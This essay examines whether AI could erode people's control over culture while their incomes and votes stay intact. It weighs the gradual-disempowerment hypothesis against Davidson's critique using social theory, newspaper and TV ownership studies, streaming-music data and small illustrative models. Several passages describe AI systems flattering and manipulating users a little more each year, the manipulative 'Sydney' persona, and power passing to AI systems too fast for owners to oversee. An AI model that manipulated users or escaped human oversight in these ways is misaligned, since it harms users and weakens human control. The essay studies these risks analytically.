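# Whether cultural disempowerment can happen without economic and political disempowerment

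## What cultural disempowerment is, and four ways it could be independent

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that AI could take away people's influence over society in small steps, without a machine uprising or a single moment of defeat. Its proponents expect this to happen in the economy, the state and culture. Disempowerment means that people in general, not just one group, lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Culture includes beliefs, practices, values and all kinds of art and media, and cultural disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to steer them.

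Researchers disagree about whether cultural disempowerment can happen on its own. Some think that whoever holds economic and political power (together, material power) decides in the end what people publish, teach and believe, so a public that keeps its material power will keep its culture too. Others think that culture shapes what people want, and so how they spend and vote, and that a public can lose its culture while incomes and elections still look healthy.

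Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the hypothesis and gave its fullest statement in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They presented a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year as *Position*, with "existential risk" in its subtitle. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller AI harms wear down institutions until a shock causes a collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both scenarios. By October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) had brought gradual disempowerment to a general audience.

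### Why the argument turns on needing people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures do roughly what people want partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, buying, boycotting and striking. The larger reason, they think, is that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought, and so have to keep people fed, schooled and more or less willing. Consumers, for example, have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. States similarly depend on people for taxes and as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on revenue from sources such as oil, depend on their citizens less and tend to answer to them less.

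This second kind of control is easy to overlook because every large economy and state so far has needed people. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds weaken, even if no AI plots to bring that about. Firms and governments that keep humans in every decision lose ground to rivals that do not, and where a system already rewards something harmful, AI pursues the reward more efficiently. Kulveit and colleagues describe this continuing until people can no longer secure even their own survival.

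### Culture without human makers, editors or readers

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the theory of cultural evolution, which treats ideas, practices and values as cultural variants that compete to be copied. Some variants spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now every variant has needed human carriers, which has limited the damage the worst could do. People also steer culture on purpose by writing, teaching, criticising and moderating.

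AI can take over each of the human roles in this process. It already produces songs, pictures, stories and essays, and people use it because it is cheap and tailored to them, even where the best humans still do better work. It also distributes culture by choosing and summarising what each person sees. Eventually it may be the audience too. Kulveit and colleagues expect a growing share of communication to run between AIs, and human creators to cater to the "tastes" of machine consumers, much as they now cater to recommendation algorithms. People in each of these roles have been able to refuse, as when a writer declined to write something, an editor declined to publish it, or a reader stopped reading. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds the role of conversation partner. People work out what they value by talking to friends, mentors and opponents, and AI companions, therapists and debating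 partners are starting to take on those roles.

People can be drawn to such systems without having become poor or voteless. Most people cannot get limitless patience and affection from other humans, and AI can supply something like it. Once enough conversation and entertainment passes through AI, staying out becomes a disadvantage too. If anything, these pressures depend on people having money and leisure to spend on companions and entertainment.

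Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two dangers in the change. Culture may evolve faster than people can build up resistance to harmful ideas, even if human taste still determines which ideas spread. Or selection itself may shift towards variants that are easy for AIs to understand and pass on. Their early example of this shift is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the texts entered the training data of later models, some of which then behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. No company designed this pattern, and it spread partly through machines. But it is a small case, and companies still had enough control over their public models to adjust them to keep the persona from emerging.

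### Living well at the margin

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people live well while their share of influence shrinks. For example, households might draw a comfortable income from dividends or state payments in a booming economy that mostly serves AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

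Kulveit and colleagues compare the relative loss of culture to the experience of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have let Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media carry cultural knowledge further, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. These cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but they are marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in the same position, with people making more art than before while machines produce most of what people watch, read and learn from. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry that people, who already fall for harmful ideologies and hyper-engaging media, would have less power to correct their culture when it goes wrong.

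The comparison shows that a people can produce culture and still have little cultural influence. It isn't evidence that people can lose cultural influence before they lose economic and political power. Settlers and their governments took land and self-rule from these peoples, and these peoples' cultures became marginal with that dispossession. The influence also passed to other humans, whereas the hypothesis is about humans in general losing it.

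Absolute cultural disempowerment takes two forms in their account. Culture might change so fast and become so strange that people could neither follow it nor benefit from it. Or it might harm them. Networks of AI systems would fight over ideas using people as material, and an ideology hostile to people could keep spreading without their help.

### Influence, and who gains it

Sermons, novels and advertisements change people's minds without disempowering them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deferring to an AI as a problem only if it has effects such as leaving the user with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. The study distinguishes this "situational" disempowerment from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. For a whole society, a reasonable counterpart is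 whether people who came to dislike a change in their culture could still undo it through schools, publishing, criticism or rules for platforms. A country whose taste shifts towards AI-written songs has lost some control only if it could not drop them later.

Culture shapes the dislikes that would lead people to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues admit this, and note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. They answer that one can still judge how a cultural pattern affects people's welfare. Sahoo goes much further and calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing", because people notice when they cannot find work but feel no loss when their wants have shifted. That may well be true, and if it is, satisfaction surveys will reveal little. But it also makes the claim that people are culturally disempowered very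 hard to refute, since their contentment can be counted as evidence for it.

Outside measures help only in part. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much widely consumed content humans make, and how common and deep relationships between people and AIs become. Sahoo combines similar quantities into an index, a weighted sum of four scores: the human share of cultural production, the human share of decisions about what circulates, how much contact people have with each other compared with AI, and the diversity of AI output relative to a human baseline. The first three measure how large a part AI plays in culture. A public that knowingly chose machine-made culture, and could reverse the choice, would get the same low scores as one that had no way out of it.

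AI might concentrate power in the few people who own it, and much of the existing debate is about that. Kulveit and colleagues raise a further possibility, that power passes to the AI systems themselves because they work too fast and on too large a scale for any owner to oversee. The early stages will probably look like a loss to other people. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that humans will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AIs. In culture, the two kinds of loss can look alike to the audience, since a viewer cannot tell whether a feed reflects its owner's wishes or a process the owner no longer follows. The difference matters for whether cultural disempowerment is independent of economic disempowerment. If owners are gaining control of culture, their wealth is an obvious possible cause, but the role of money is less clear if nobody is in control.

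### Onset, sufficiency, order and persistence

Kulveit and colleagues set out to show how each of the three systems "could independently lose alignment with human preferences". They also warn that a failure in one system should be expected to spread, because the channels between systems carry harmful influence as readily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its economic power to influence both policy and public attitudes. The two claims are compatible if one system can start to fail on its own and then cause the others to fail. However, they support the claim that failures can start separately only by describing how this could happen. Their chapter on culture describes pressures that would operate on a prosperous, enfranchised public, but it gives no historical case or formal model in which culture fails and the other two systems do not.

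"Independent" is also ambiguous in this dispute. It can refer to any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

*Onset* is the claim that cultural disempowerment can start without economic or political disempowerment. In a town where everyone still has a job and a vote, AI systems might come to write and select nearly all of the local news, without any resident knowing how to change what they cover. Cultural disempowerment would have begun there, though it might never become serious.

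*Sufficiency* is the claim that cultural disempowerment can be a grave loss even if economic or political loss never follows. Suppose the members of a closed sect keep their salaries and their votes but have let a leader decide what they read, whom they marry and what they may doubt. Most people would call that a serious loss of freedom. A society could in principle be in the same condition.

*Order* is the claim that cultural loss can come first and cause material loss. For example, a public that has come to see human judgement as embarrassing might vote to hand its courts and budgets to AI systems.

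*Persistence* is the claim that cultural loss can last even after a people regains economic and political power. For example, a people may win back its land and legislature two generations after parents stopped teaching their children its language, when no children speak it anymore.

Order implies onset, because a cause must come before its effect, but the reverse doesn't hold, since the town could keep its jobs and votes for decades. Persistence is compatible with a thoroughly materialist view of how the loss began, since conquest can destroy a culture that restitution then fails to restore. Sahoo takes the most ambitious position, calling culture "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral", from which bad politics, bad economic regulation and faster adoption of AI follow in turn. Sahoo's evidence is that recommendation algorithms have supposedly shifted elections and eroded trust in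 institutions, but the only work cited is from 2014, which is thin support for a claim about what comes first.

The result of a test of onset can depend on whether loss is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose the public's income grows by 3% a year while the income of AI companies grows by 30%. The public has lost nothing in absolute terms, so a cultural loss at that moment would look independent. But its economic disempowerment has already begun in relative terms, and the cultural loss may be a consequence. A case for independence at onset therefore has to establish what was happening to the public's share of wealth and power, not only that people were comfortable.

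### Ruling ideas, switchmen and the sources of power

Social theorists debated a version of this question long before AI. In *The German Ideology* (1845–46), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued that cultural power depends on economic power: "The ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas." In their account, the class that controls material production also controls the means of "mental production", so people without those means are subject to its ideas. Thinkers within the ruling class may quarrel with its more active members, but the quarrel ends when the class itself is in danger. Marx and Engels also held that revolutionary ideas presuppose a revolutionary class, and that without the material conditions for revolution, it makes no practical difference how often the idea has been expressed.

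Marx allows that the different sides of society act on one another, but on his account we should still look behind any cultural loss for a change in who owns the means of making culture. His view has some support today, since Kulveit and colleagues observe that companies with heavy investments in frontier AI own most of the largest social media sites. However, his account risks being circular. If every idea that wins counts as the ruling class's idea because it has won, no case could show culture changing by itself.

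Max Weber's *The Social Psychology of the World Religions* (published in English by Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills in 1946) takes a middle position. Weber wrote that interests, not ideas, directly govern what people do. But interests can be ideal, such as an interest in salvation, as well as material, and the "world images" that ideas create have often worked like railway switchmen, setting the track along which interests push people. People who hoped for a just kingdom on earth and people who hoped to escape the cycle of rebirth both wanted redemption, but their picture of the world determined what they wanted redemption from. Weber thought that the social position of a religion's leading followers shaped its values, and that those values in turn shaped whole ways of life. This leaves room for order in the sense above, with culture setting the direction in which interests push people.

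In his essay on bureaucracy, Weber also denied that being indispensable brings power, because if it did, slaves would have ruled wherever free men scorned work. This counts against the view that human labour guarantees human influence. It does less harm to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which needs only the weaker claim that a system that depends on people will collapse if it fails them badly enough. Slave owners, for example, had to keep their slaves alive even though the slaves had little say.

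In *The Sources of Social Power*, a multi-volume history, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political power, each partly independent of the others. He rejects the view that material conditions explain social change. Ideological power, a term he prefers to the vaguer "culture", comes from people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and from the limits of what anyone can know for certain. Ideas also spread wherever people communicate, including beyond the reach of markets and armies.

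Mann argues that this autonomy comes and goes. In stable periods, ideologies mostly justify the institutions they sit inside and have very little power of their own, which Marxists took to be true of all periods. In a crisis, when the old beliefs no longer explain what is happening and no alternative has a track record, new ideologies can cut across existing networks and build their own. Most people cannot sustain that intensity for long, and the new ideology becomes routine. If Mann is right, culture will look more dependent than it is in calm decades, and we should look for it changing first during upheavals. But the carriers of new ideologies in his account are people, usually younger activists behind a charismatic leader, who need food, money and followers. Neither he nor Marx nor Weber had to consider an idea whose carriers could do without all three.

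## Whether audiences or owners decide what culture is made

Marx and Engels thought that the class that owns the means of producing ideas decides which ideas prevail. Tom Davidson also ties control of culture to wealth in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks that if people stay much richer than AIs, they will probably keep control of their culture too, because they will be its customers and will own the AIs that make it. If he is right, cultural disempowerment is unlikely while the public keeps its wealth.

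### People as customers

Davidson's argument starts with who has the money. He expects people to stop earning wages but keep owning capital, which AIs could invest for them. If AIs earned wages, he expects competition among easily copied AIs to push those wages down to roughly the cost of their computing power, leaving them little to spend. Governments could also tax AIs' earnings. Commenters on the post doubted parts of this. Some AIs might earn more than their running costs and reinvest the surplus, as successful companies do. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, and people with no wages to fall back on lose far more if the state stops enforcing it.

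Those doubts concern whether people will lose economic power. To test whether people could lose cultural influence alone, we can assume they keep their economic power. But this assumption compares all people with all AIs, so it could hold even if most people had little economic power. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own capital, and his condition would be met if a few thousand owners outspent all AIs combined. Their tastes would then dominate demand. Everyone else would have lost economic and cultural influence together, so this would not be a case of cultural disempowerment without economic disempowerment.

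Davidson accepts that AIs will probably make most of what people read and watch, but he doubts that this gives AIs control over it, since somebody has to want the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect AIs to become an audience as well, but Davidson thinks they only support the claim that people will stop being the main consumers by repeating their conclusion about the economy. He grants that an ideology favouring human extinction becomes more dangerous once AIs do the work, because groups that promote it no longer lose out to their rivals by dying. He thinks it would still find few customers, because people have strong instincts against dying and would hold most of the wealth. He also thinks AIs that pass a harmful culture among themselves would lose business, provided that people could understand the harm, because people would rather pay for AI systems that are good for them.

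Demand protects people in this way only if they want what is good for them. Davidson admits that products such as TikTok already exploit psychological weaknesses, but argues that people will copy those who visibly flourish. His critics reply that culture itself produces consumers' wants.

Being a thousand times richer than the AIs does not give an audience a thousand times more say over a free feed. Advertisers pay for much of what people watch and read, and the audience contributes its time. Rich people have no more hours in the day than poor people, and an AI with no money can still supply what fills those hours. Wealth matters somewhat, since advertisers pay more to reach people who can buy more.

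Davidson also wrote the best case he could for the view he was criticising. In one part of it, companies sell AIs that flatter and manipulate their users a little more subtly each year. Users like this in the short term, and the market responds to that rather than to what they would later be glad to have heard. A few companies keep offering truthful AI to the minority who want it, while everyone else denies that it is any more truthful. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely on the scale he described. One reason is that AIs will have to be truthful wherever users can check them, and their truthfulness might carry over to matters users can't check.

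### Owners who compete for clicks

Davidson also sees ownership as a protection against cultural disempowerment. When one critic argued that whoever produces most of the culture sets what consumers want, Davidson replied that humans would own and control the AIs producing it, and so would still control this influence on their preferences.

A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf asked why, in that case, humans already farm clickbait. The owners of a future content company need not be malicious or even have opinions about what it publishes. They might hold shares in a "Clickbait Spam-maxxing Twitter AI bot corp" that competes with similar companies for attention. If one company switches to calmer and more accurate material, it loses clicks and revenue to the others. A shareholder who dislikes the product can sell, but the buyer will want the same returns. Humans own every company in this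 market, but none of them would have chosen the content it produces.

This is a good objection to the claim that ownership is enough, but how much it matters depends on how fierce the competition is. An owner with comfortable profits can give up some clicks. Davidson, discussing competition more generally, also points out that there are few large AI companies and that governments can regulate them. But the conditions that let owners steer culture also keep everyone else out of the decisions. A handful of dominant companies could agree to stop making manipulative content, and the public would then depend on what those companies wanted. If hundreds of companies were competing, no owner would have much choice.

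Another reply under the post suggests that Kulveit and colleagues already have a present-day example in mind. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, many of whom live on what Twitter pays them for posts, often influence right-wing discussion in the United States. The commenter thinks they influence even Elon Musk, who owns the platform and is more than ten million times richer. The comment gives no data for this. Davidson answered that the analogy is imperfect because humans would own the AIs that replaced these accounts. But the accounts already have human owners, and what they post depends heavily on what the platform rewards. That would be equally true of an AI working for the same payments.

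One commenter had argued that culture and the economy are tightly coupled, but that this gives no reason to expect them to keep each other healthy, since both could go wrong together. Davidson had wondered why systems that start in good shape would not keep each other there, and he still thought that outcome likelier. But he later agreed that culture would shift towards handing decisions to AI "even absent economic disempowerment", driven by ordinary economic competition. He thereby conceded, or nearly conceded, that cultural disempowerment can begin without economic disempowerment. He still disagrees about how far the shift would go and whether it would leave people worse off, which he thinks depends mostly on how well the AIs serve human interests.

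### How much persuasion money can buy

So far both sides have assumed that whoever has the most resources has the most cultural influence. Another commenter questioned this by asking why European kings and aristocrats gave up power. The commenter thinks this was partly because most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and their writing sometimes genuinely persuaded the aristocrats who read it. If AIs become the most engaging writers, they might persuade people to give up power in the same way.

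The commenter then pointed out that wit was scarce in Voltaire's time. The court of Louis XVI read him because he was far wittier than the few humorists on its own side, but it would probably have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered the aristocracy. Once AI makes wit plentiful, a small share of the world's resources may be enough to produce content that is nearly as engaging as content can be. If groups friendly to humans fund 1% of the AIs that make content, groups friendly to AI fund the other 99%, and both reach roughly the same quality, audiences will choose the message they find more appealing, which the commenter expects to be the pro-human one.

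The claim depends on how quickly extra spending stops improving the content. As an invented illustration, suppose the quality of a group's content is R/(R+k), where R is the group's percentage of all resources and k is the percentage at which its content reaches half the best possible quality. Suppose also that a group's pull on an audience is the quality of its content multiplied by the appeal of its message. A group with 1% of resources then matches the pull of a group with 99% when its message is 99(1+k)/(99+k) times as appealing.

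| k | Quality with 1% of resources | Quality with 99% | Appeal the smaller group needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2 times |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 5.7 times |

If returns flatten early, with k at 0.1, the small group can make up a ninety-nine-fold disadvantage with a message that people like about 10% more. If they flatten late, with k at 5, its message has to be nearly six times as appealing, and few messages are. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real curve may have a different shape and probably differs between kinds of culture. A song or a joke may soon stop benefiting from more investment, while an AI companion that remembers years of conversation, or a platform that everyone's friends already use, may keep benefiting for much longer.

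Economic growth might help the smaller group. If total resources rose tenfold and half-quality content still cost the same, a k of 5 would fall to 0.5, and the group would need only about one and a half times the appeal. But audiences may judge content against the best they have seen, in which case the cost of keeping up would rise with everyone's budget. The formula also leaves out that a group with 99% of the resources could buy the platforms and decide what they recommend.

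The commenter offered saturation as a reason for hope even in a world where AIs control most of the economy, but it also weakens Davidson's argument. If 1% of the resources can persuade nearly as well as 99%, people who hold 99% of the wealth cannot outspend a harmful culture backed by the other 1%, and would have to rely on their taste for protection. So if persuasion saturates early, cultural control depends less on wealth, and people could lose either one while keeping the other. If it saturates late, wealth does protect culture, as Davidson says, but people who lose their wealth should expect to lose their culture as well.

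The commenter also suspected that Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right about a lot of things, and hoped that in an open contest of ideas, AI persuaders would convince people to give up power only where that was the right choice. The commenter was not certain of this, and it would require audiences to be good judges as well as hard to outspend, which is more than the rest of the argument requires.

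### Readers, viewers and the owners of news

Researchers can test whether audiences or private owners have more effect on American news by comparing what outlets publish with the politics of both. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured the political slant of 433 daily newspapers, which together sold about 74% of the country's daily copies. They searched 2005 congressional speeches for phrases that one party used much more than the other. For example, Republicans called the federal tax on inheritances the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro scored each paper by how closely the wording of its news coverage resembled that of either party. They then compared the scores with how local people voted, where each paper sold, and which party its owners gave money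 to.

The newspapers' slant tended to match their readers' politics. Within a state, readers' politics explained about 22% of the differences in slant, while the owner's identity explained about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After allowing for region and local politics, two papers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two picked at random. The average paper's slant was close to the one that would have earned it the most money. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that a paper that moved one standard deviation from that point (roughly the typical gap between a paper and the average) would have lost about 18% of its variable profit, though the margin of error is wide.

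To test whether newspapers had shaped their readers' politics rather than the reverse, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which predicts how an area votes but is unlikely to have been caused by a newspaper's slant. The estimated effect of readers' politics on newspapers' slant hardly changed. Gentzkow and Shapiro don't deny that newspapers influence beliefs, but they do deny that this influence explains much of the match between newspapers' slant and local politics.

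This supports Davidson, especially because Gentzkow and Shapiro treated each paper as a local monopoly. Readers had influence even without a second paper to switch to, since they could stop buying the first. But the scale runs only from one party's language to the other's, so a belief shared by both parties and all the owners would not show up on it. Marx and Engels were describing that kind of dominance.

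The evidence from television is different. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) examines what happened when Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conglomerate with a conservative reputation, bought a smaller company's stations in September 2017. Martin and McCrain split transcripts from 743 local stations into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes and used software to sort them by topic. They compared the stations Sinclair had bought with others in the same markets, before and after the sale, so that changes in the news or in local tastes would affect both groups.

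Sinclair's new stations gave about three percentage points more of their time to national politics, an increase of roughly a quarter, and covered local politics less. Their language moved to the right by about one standard deviation, measured across stations. They lost only around 600 households per programme relative to their competitors, about 2.5% of a typical audience, and that loss could be due to chance. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that a newspaper that strayed as far, measured across newspapers, would lose 18% of its profit.

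The two figures measure different things over different periods, and Martin and McCrain could follow viewers for only three months after the sale. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had about 7,000 fewer households per news programme than their local rivals, nearly 30% of a typical audience, so viewers may leave slowly. But viewers also have a largely non-political reason to stay, because local news includes weather, sport and crime reports. Sinclair also gains by ignoring viewers, because it can make one segment on national politics and show it everywhere, whereas a story about a town council is useful in only one market.

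Martin and McCrain think these savings explain at least part of the change. Sinclair's stations increased their coverage of the scandals around President Trump about as much as their coverage of foreign policy, which a purely partisan owner would have had little reason to do. If they are right, coverage changed partly because national news was cheaper to make, and viewers had little influence over the change.

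Other owners made different choices. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) studied 216 purchases of stations by the three largest television groups. Sinclair cut coverage of local places and politicians by about 10%. Nexstar, a group of similar size, raised it by a similar amount, and Gray made no significant change. Viewers again responded weakly. The study found no detectable loss of audience after Sinclair's purchases and could rule out a drop of more than about 2.7%. Martin and colleagues infer that viewers put little pressure on owners who interfere with the news, whatever the owners' motive.

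They also found no measurable effect on what people knew about their members of Congress. Most areas have several stations that make their own news, and ownership rules generally stop one company from owning more than one of the top four in an area. An owner could therefore change a station without changing most of what local people saw.

Audiences, then, seem to constrain owners when the content is their main reason for coming, and much less when it comes with something else they want. In this respect, AI assistants look more like the television stations. Someone who uses an assistant for email, shopping and work is unlikely to drop it because its news summaries have drifted. It then matters a great deal whether anyone else can offer that person a different summary, and a market with two or three dominant assistants would lack the protection that the television rules provide. However, AI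 weakens one of Sinclair's reasons for ignoring its viewers, because it makes tailoring a story to a small town much cheaper.

### Music that people upload and hardly anyone plays

Streaming services can compare the supply of music directly with demand, because they count both uploads and plays. On Deezer, a French service, AI-generated tracks made up about 10% of daily uploads in January 2025 and 18% by April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) put the figure at about 44% in spring 2026. In June, the share passed half on the busiest days, at around 90,000 tracks a day.

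Those tracks made up only 1–3% of all streams on Deezer, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Even this overstates the human audience, because up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. In these cases, people used bots or similar tricks to collect royalties. If the 85% still holds, people listening to AI music account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of streams.

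So AI can come to dominate production without much effect on what people hear, which is roughly what Davidson would predict. This is also a reason to be cautious about measures such as Sahoo's index, which includes the human share of cultural production. On Deezer that share fell from about 90% to about half in a year and a half, and most listeners would have had no reason to notice.

However, Deezer detects AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason that so few people play them. The low figure therefore reflects the owner's decision as well as listeners' preferences, and it does not show how much AI music people would play on a service that recommended it freely.

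Many listeners probably have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, about 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, which the polling company Ipsos ran with 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. In an earlier Deezer survey, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. The 57% and 74% figures come from different groups, and a single track was enough to count toward the first. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

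Audience demand has less influence over what music is made if listeners can't tell which songs are AI-generated. Many do have a preference, and 41% of streaming users would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. In a separate survey by the music-data company Luminate, reported by Michigan Public, interest in AI music fell over six months of 2025, mostly because people who had liked the idea turned against it. But listeners who can't hear the difference need someone to label the songs before they can act on such a preference, and at present the company that runs the service usually decides whether to do that.

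Deezer has labelled AI albums since 2025 and plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that hides AI music from search results. The owner of a service that could pay less for AI songs than for human ones would have the same kind of reason to promote them that Sinclair had to promote national news, as long as few customers left because of it. A listener who wants songs by people would be worse off on that service than on Deezer, even with the same income.

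## Whether money and votes protect people whose preferences culture has shaped

Davidson's argument that wealth protects culture relies on customers who still want something their culture has stopped providing, such as a listener who wants songs made by people and can't find them. People use money and votes to get what they want, so neither helps if culture has changed what they want. This is the strongest reason to think that people could lose their culture while their incomes and elections stay intact.

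Kulveit told Davidson, in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that whoever produces most of the culture sets what consumers want. Economists, by contrast, mostly take consumers' preferences as given and ask how well markets satisfy them. Kulveit's *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026) gives the example of the large crosses on Alpine summits, which took effort and money to put up. Human biology explains why people pay for food and warmth, but it's hard to see how it would explain paying for a summit cross. That want comes from a particular culture, and people with the same money and a different culture would have spent it on something else.

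Kulveit concludes that for people with hijacked preferences, "it doesn't help that you have economic power, political power, or the vote". Kulveit thinks the Xhosa of southern Africa, who killed their own cattle in 1856–57 because of a prophecy, would have voted to do it.

A commenter on the essay who lives in Belgium suggested a strict test for such claims, which is whether they would hold if nobody ever overthrew the Belgian government, it held multi-party elections every four years, and the police still arrested anyone who tried to take people's savings. Kulveit had listed several things that could go wrong even then. People might come to believe that AIs are their rightful successors and give them their resources, a view called successionism. They might plug themselves into machines that supply constant pleasure and stop caring about anything else. Or they might follow an ideology that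 claims to have solved morality and asks them for sacrifices. The police can't help in any of these cases, because the owners are giving their property away.

Kulveit's present-day example is Elon Musk. Kulveit thinks poor, anonymous posters have helped shape Musk's views. Davidson answered that the ideas that are bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence, and that an idea that left him constantly addicted to his phone would not spread by his example. Kulveit later called the belief that money protects people from ideas "empirically extremely wrong". Nobody in the exchange offers evidence of where Musk's views came from, and he could have already leaned towards them and looked for accounts that agreed with him. The example makes it plausible that wealth doesn't stop people from absorbing ideas, but it doesn't show how much damage those ideas do.

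### Lukes's third dimension of power

Political scientists in the twentieth century similarly argued about how to tell who has power. Robert Dahl looked at who got their way when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that power can also keep an issue off the agenda, so that no open disagreement takes place. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes added a third dimension, in which power stops a grievance from forming. He asked whether the supreme exercise of power was not "to get others to have the desires you want them to have" (quoted in Social Theory Applied, *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension*, 2013).

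Suppose a town doesn't limit the use of AI tutors in its schools. Parents who wanted a limit might have lost a vote, which Dahl would count as an exercise of power. The council might never have scheduled the vote, which Bachrach and Baratz would count as one. Or parents might have come to think of human teachers as second-rate, so nobody asked for a limit. The town's elections could be equally honest in all three cases, and someone who looked only at complaints would find nothing wrong in the third case.

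Lukes gives a reason not to treat contentment as proof that people have kept their influence, but he doesn't show that cultural disempowerment can happen by itself. In his account it is mainly the powerful who shape other people's wants, though they may not intend to or even notice. The philosopher Jon Elster objected in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that this is ambiguous, because rulers may benefit from their subjects' resignation without having caused it. People often resign themselves without any help. The objection matters more for AI, because a company that tunes a recommendation system for viewing time may have no opinion about what its users should believe. If their wants change anyway, it is hard to say who has exercised power over them. The users may still have lost influence, because one side can lose it without another gaining it.

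People who set out to shape what the public wants will usually be rich. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need public support for the policies they favour. Persuasion used to be slow and blunt, so they had to accept public opinion largely as they found it. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, they gain more control over opinion, and the model predicts that they will move it towards polarisation faster. Citizens can still vote, but their votes do little to protect them. Because the elites' resources cause the change, as Marx and Engels would have expected, this example shows that elections can fail to protect people, but not that culture can fail on its own.

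Sahoo starts from the idea that cultural loss hides itself, whereas boycotts, public consultations and elections all depend on people noticing that something is wrong. Sahoo therefore wants safeguards in place before an AI product reaches the public, mainly permanent citizens' assemblies, with members drawn by lot, whose decisions about AI in culture would bind regulators. Acting early is meant to let people judge a product before it shapes their preferences. This can work only for new kinds of product, because AI companions and feeds are already widely used and assembly members would bring whatever preferences those products had given them.

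Sahoo may also exaggerate how hard the loss is to notice. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research on how preferences form and describe them as layered. People have immediate wants, practical goals, an idea of who they are, and more abstract values, and these often conflict. Someone can spend every evening on a feed and wish they hadn't. As long as people's values change more slowly than their habits, they have a reason to object to those habits, and they can use money and votes to act on the objection. The loss is much harder to notice once their values have changed too, which often takes a new generation.

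### A value that loses ground each generation

A small model shows how this could happen. Take some value, such as the conviction that a human being should judge criminal cases, and let *p* be the share of people who hold it. Each child takes after its parents with probability *d*. Otherwise it copies the surrounding culture. A share *m* of that culture always favours the rival view, whatever people themselves think, and the rest reflects the population. The next generation's share is then

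*p′* = *dp* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *m*)*p* = [1 − (1 − *d*)*m*] *p*

The term *dp* is the fraction of children who get the value from their parents, and the other term is the fraction who pick it up from people around them. If *m* is zero, the share never changes, because the children who drop their parents' value are balanced by those who acquire it. If *d* is 0.6 and *m* is 0.3, the share is multiplied by 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88 each generation, so it halves in about 5.4 generations, or roughly 135 to 160 years.

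Suppose that 80% of people hold the value at the start, and that the share falls to 55% after three generations and 48% after four. Voters could then abolish human judges in an honest election, with everyone voting for what they want. Nobody has lost money or been denied a ballot, and income doesn't appear in the formula.

Money can still matter by changing *d* or *m*.

| Situation | *d* | *m* | Share kept each generation | Generations to halve |
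|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 5.4 |
| Parents spend more on time at home or like-minded schools | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 11.2 |
| The public pays for media that reflect its own views | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 17.0 |
| AI tutors and companions fill much of childhood | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 1.3 |

These values are illustrative. Doubling everyone's income would leave the first row as it is unless people spent the extra money in one of these ways. The extra money could also move families towards the last row, since they could buy more AI tutoring and company for their children. But parents may try harder to pass on a value as it becomes rarer, as they do in a model by the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier. In that case *d* rises as *p* falls, and the decline can stop.

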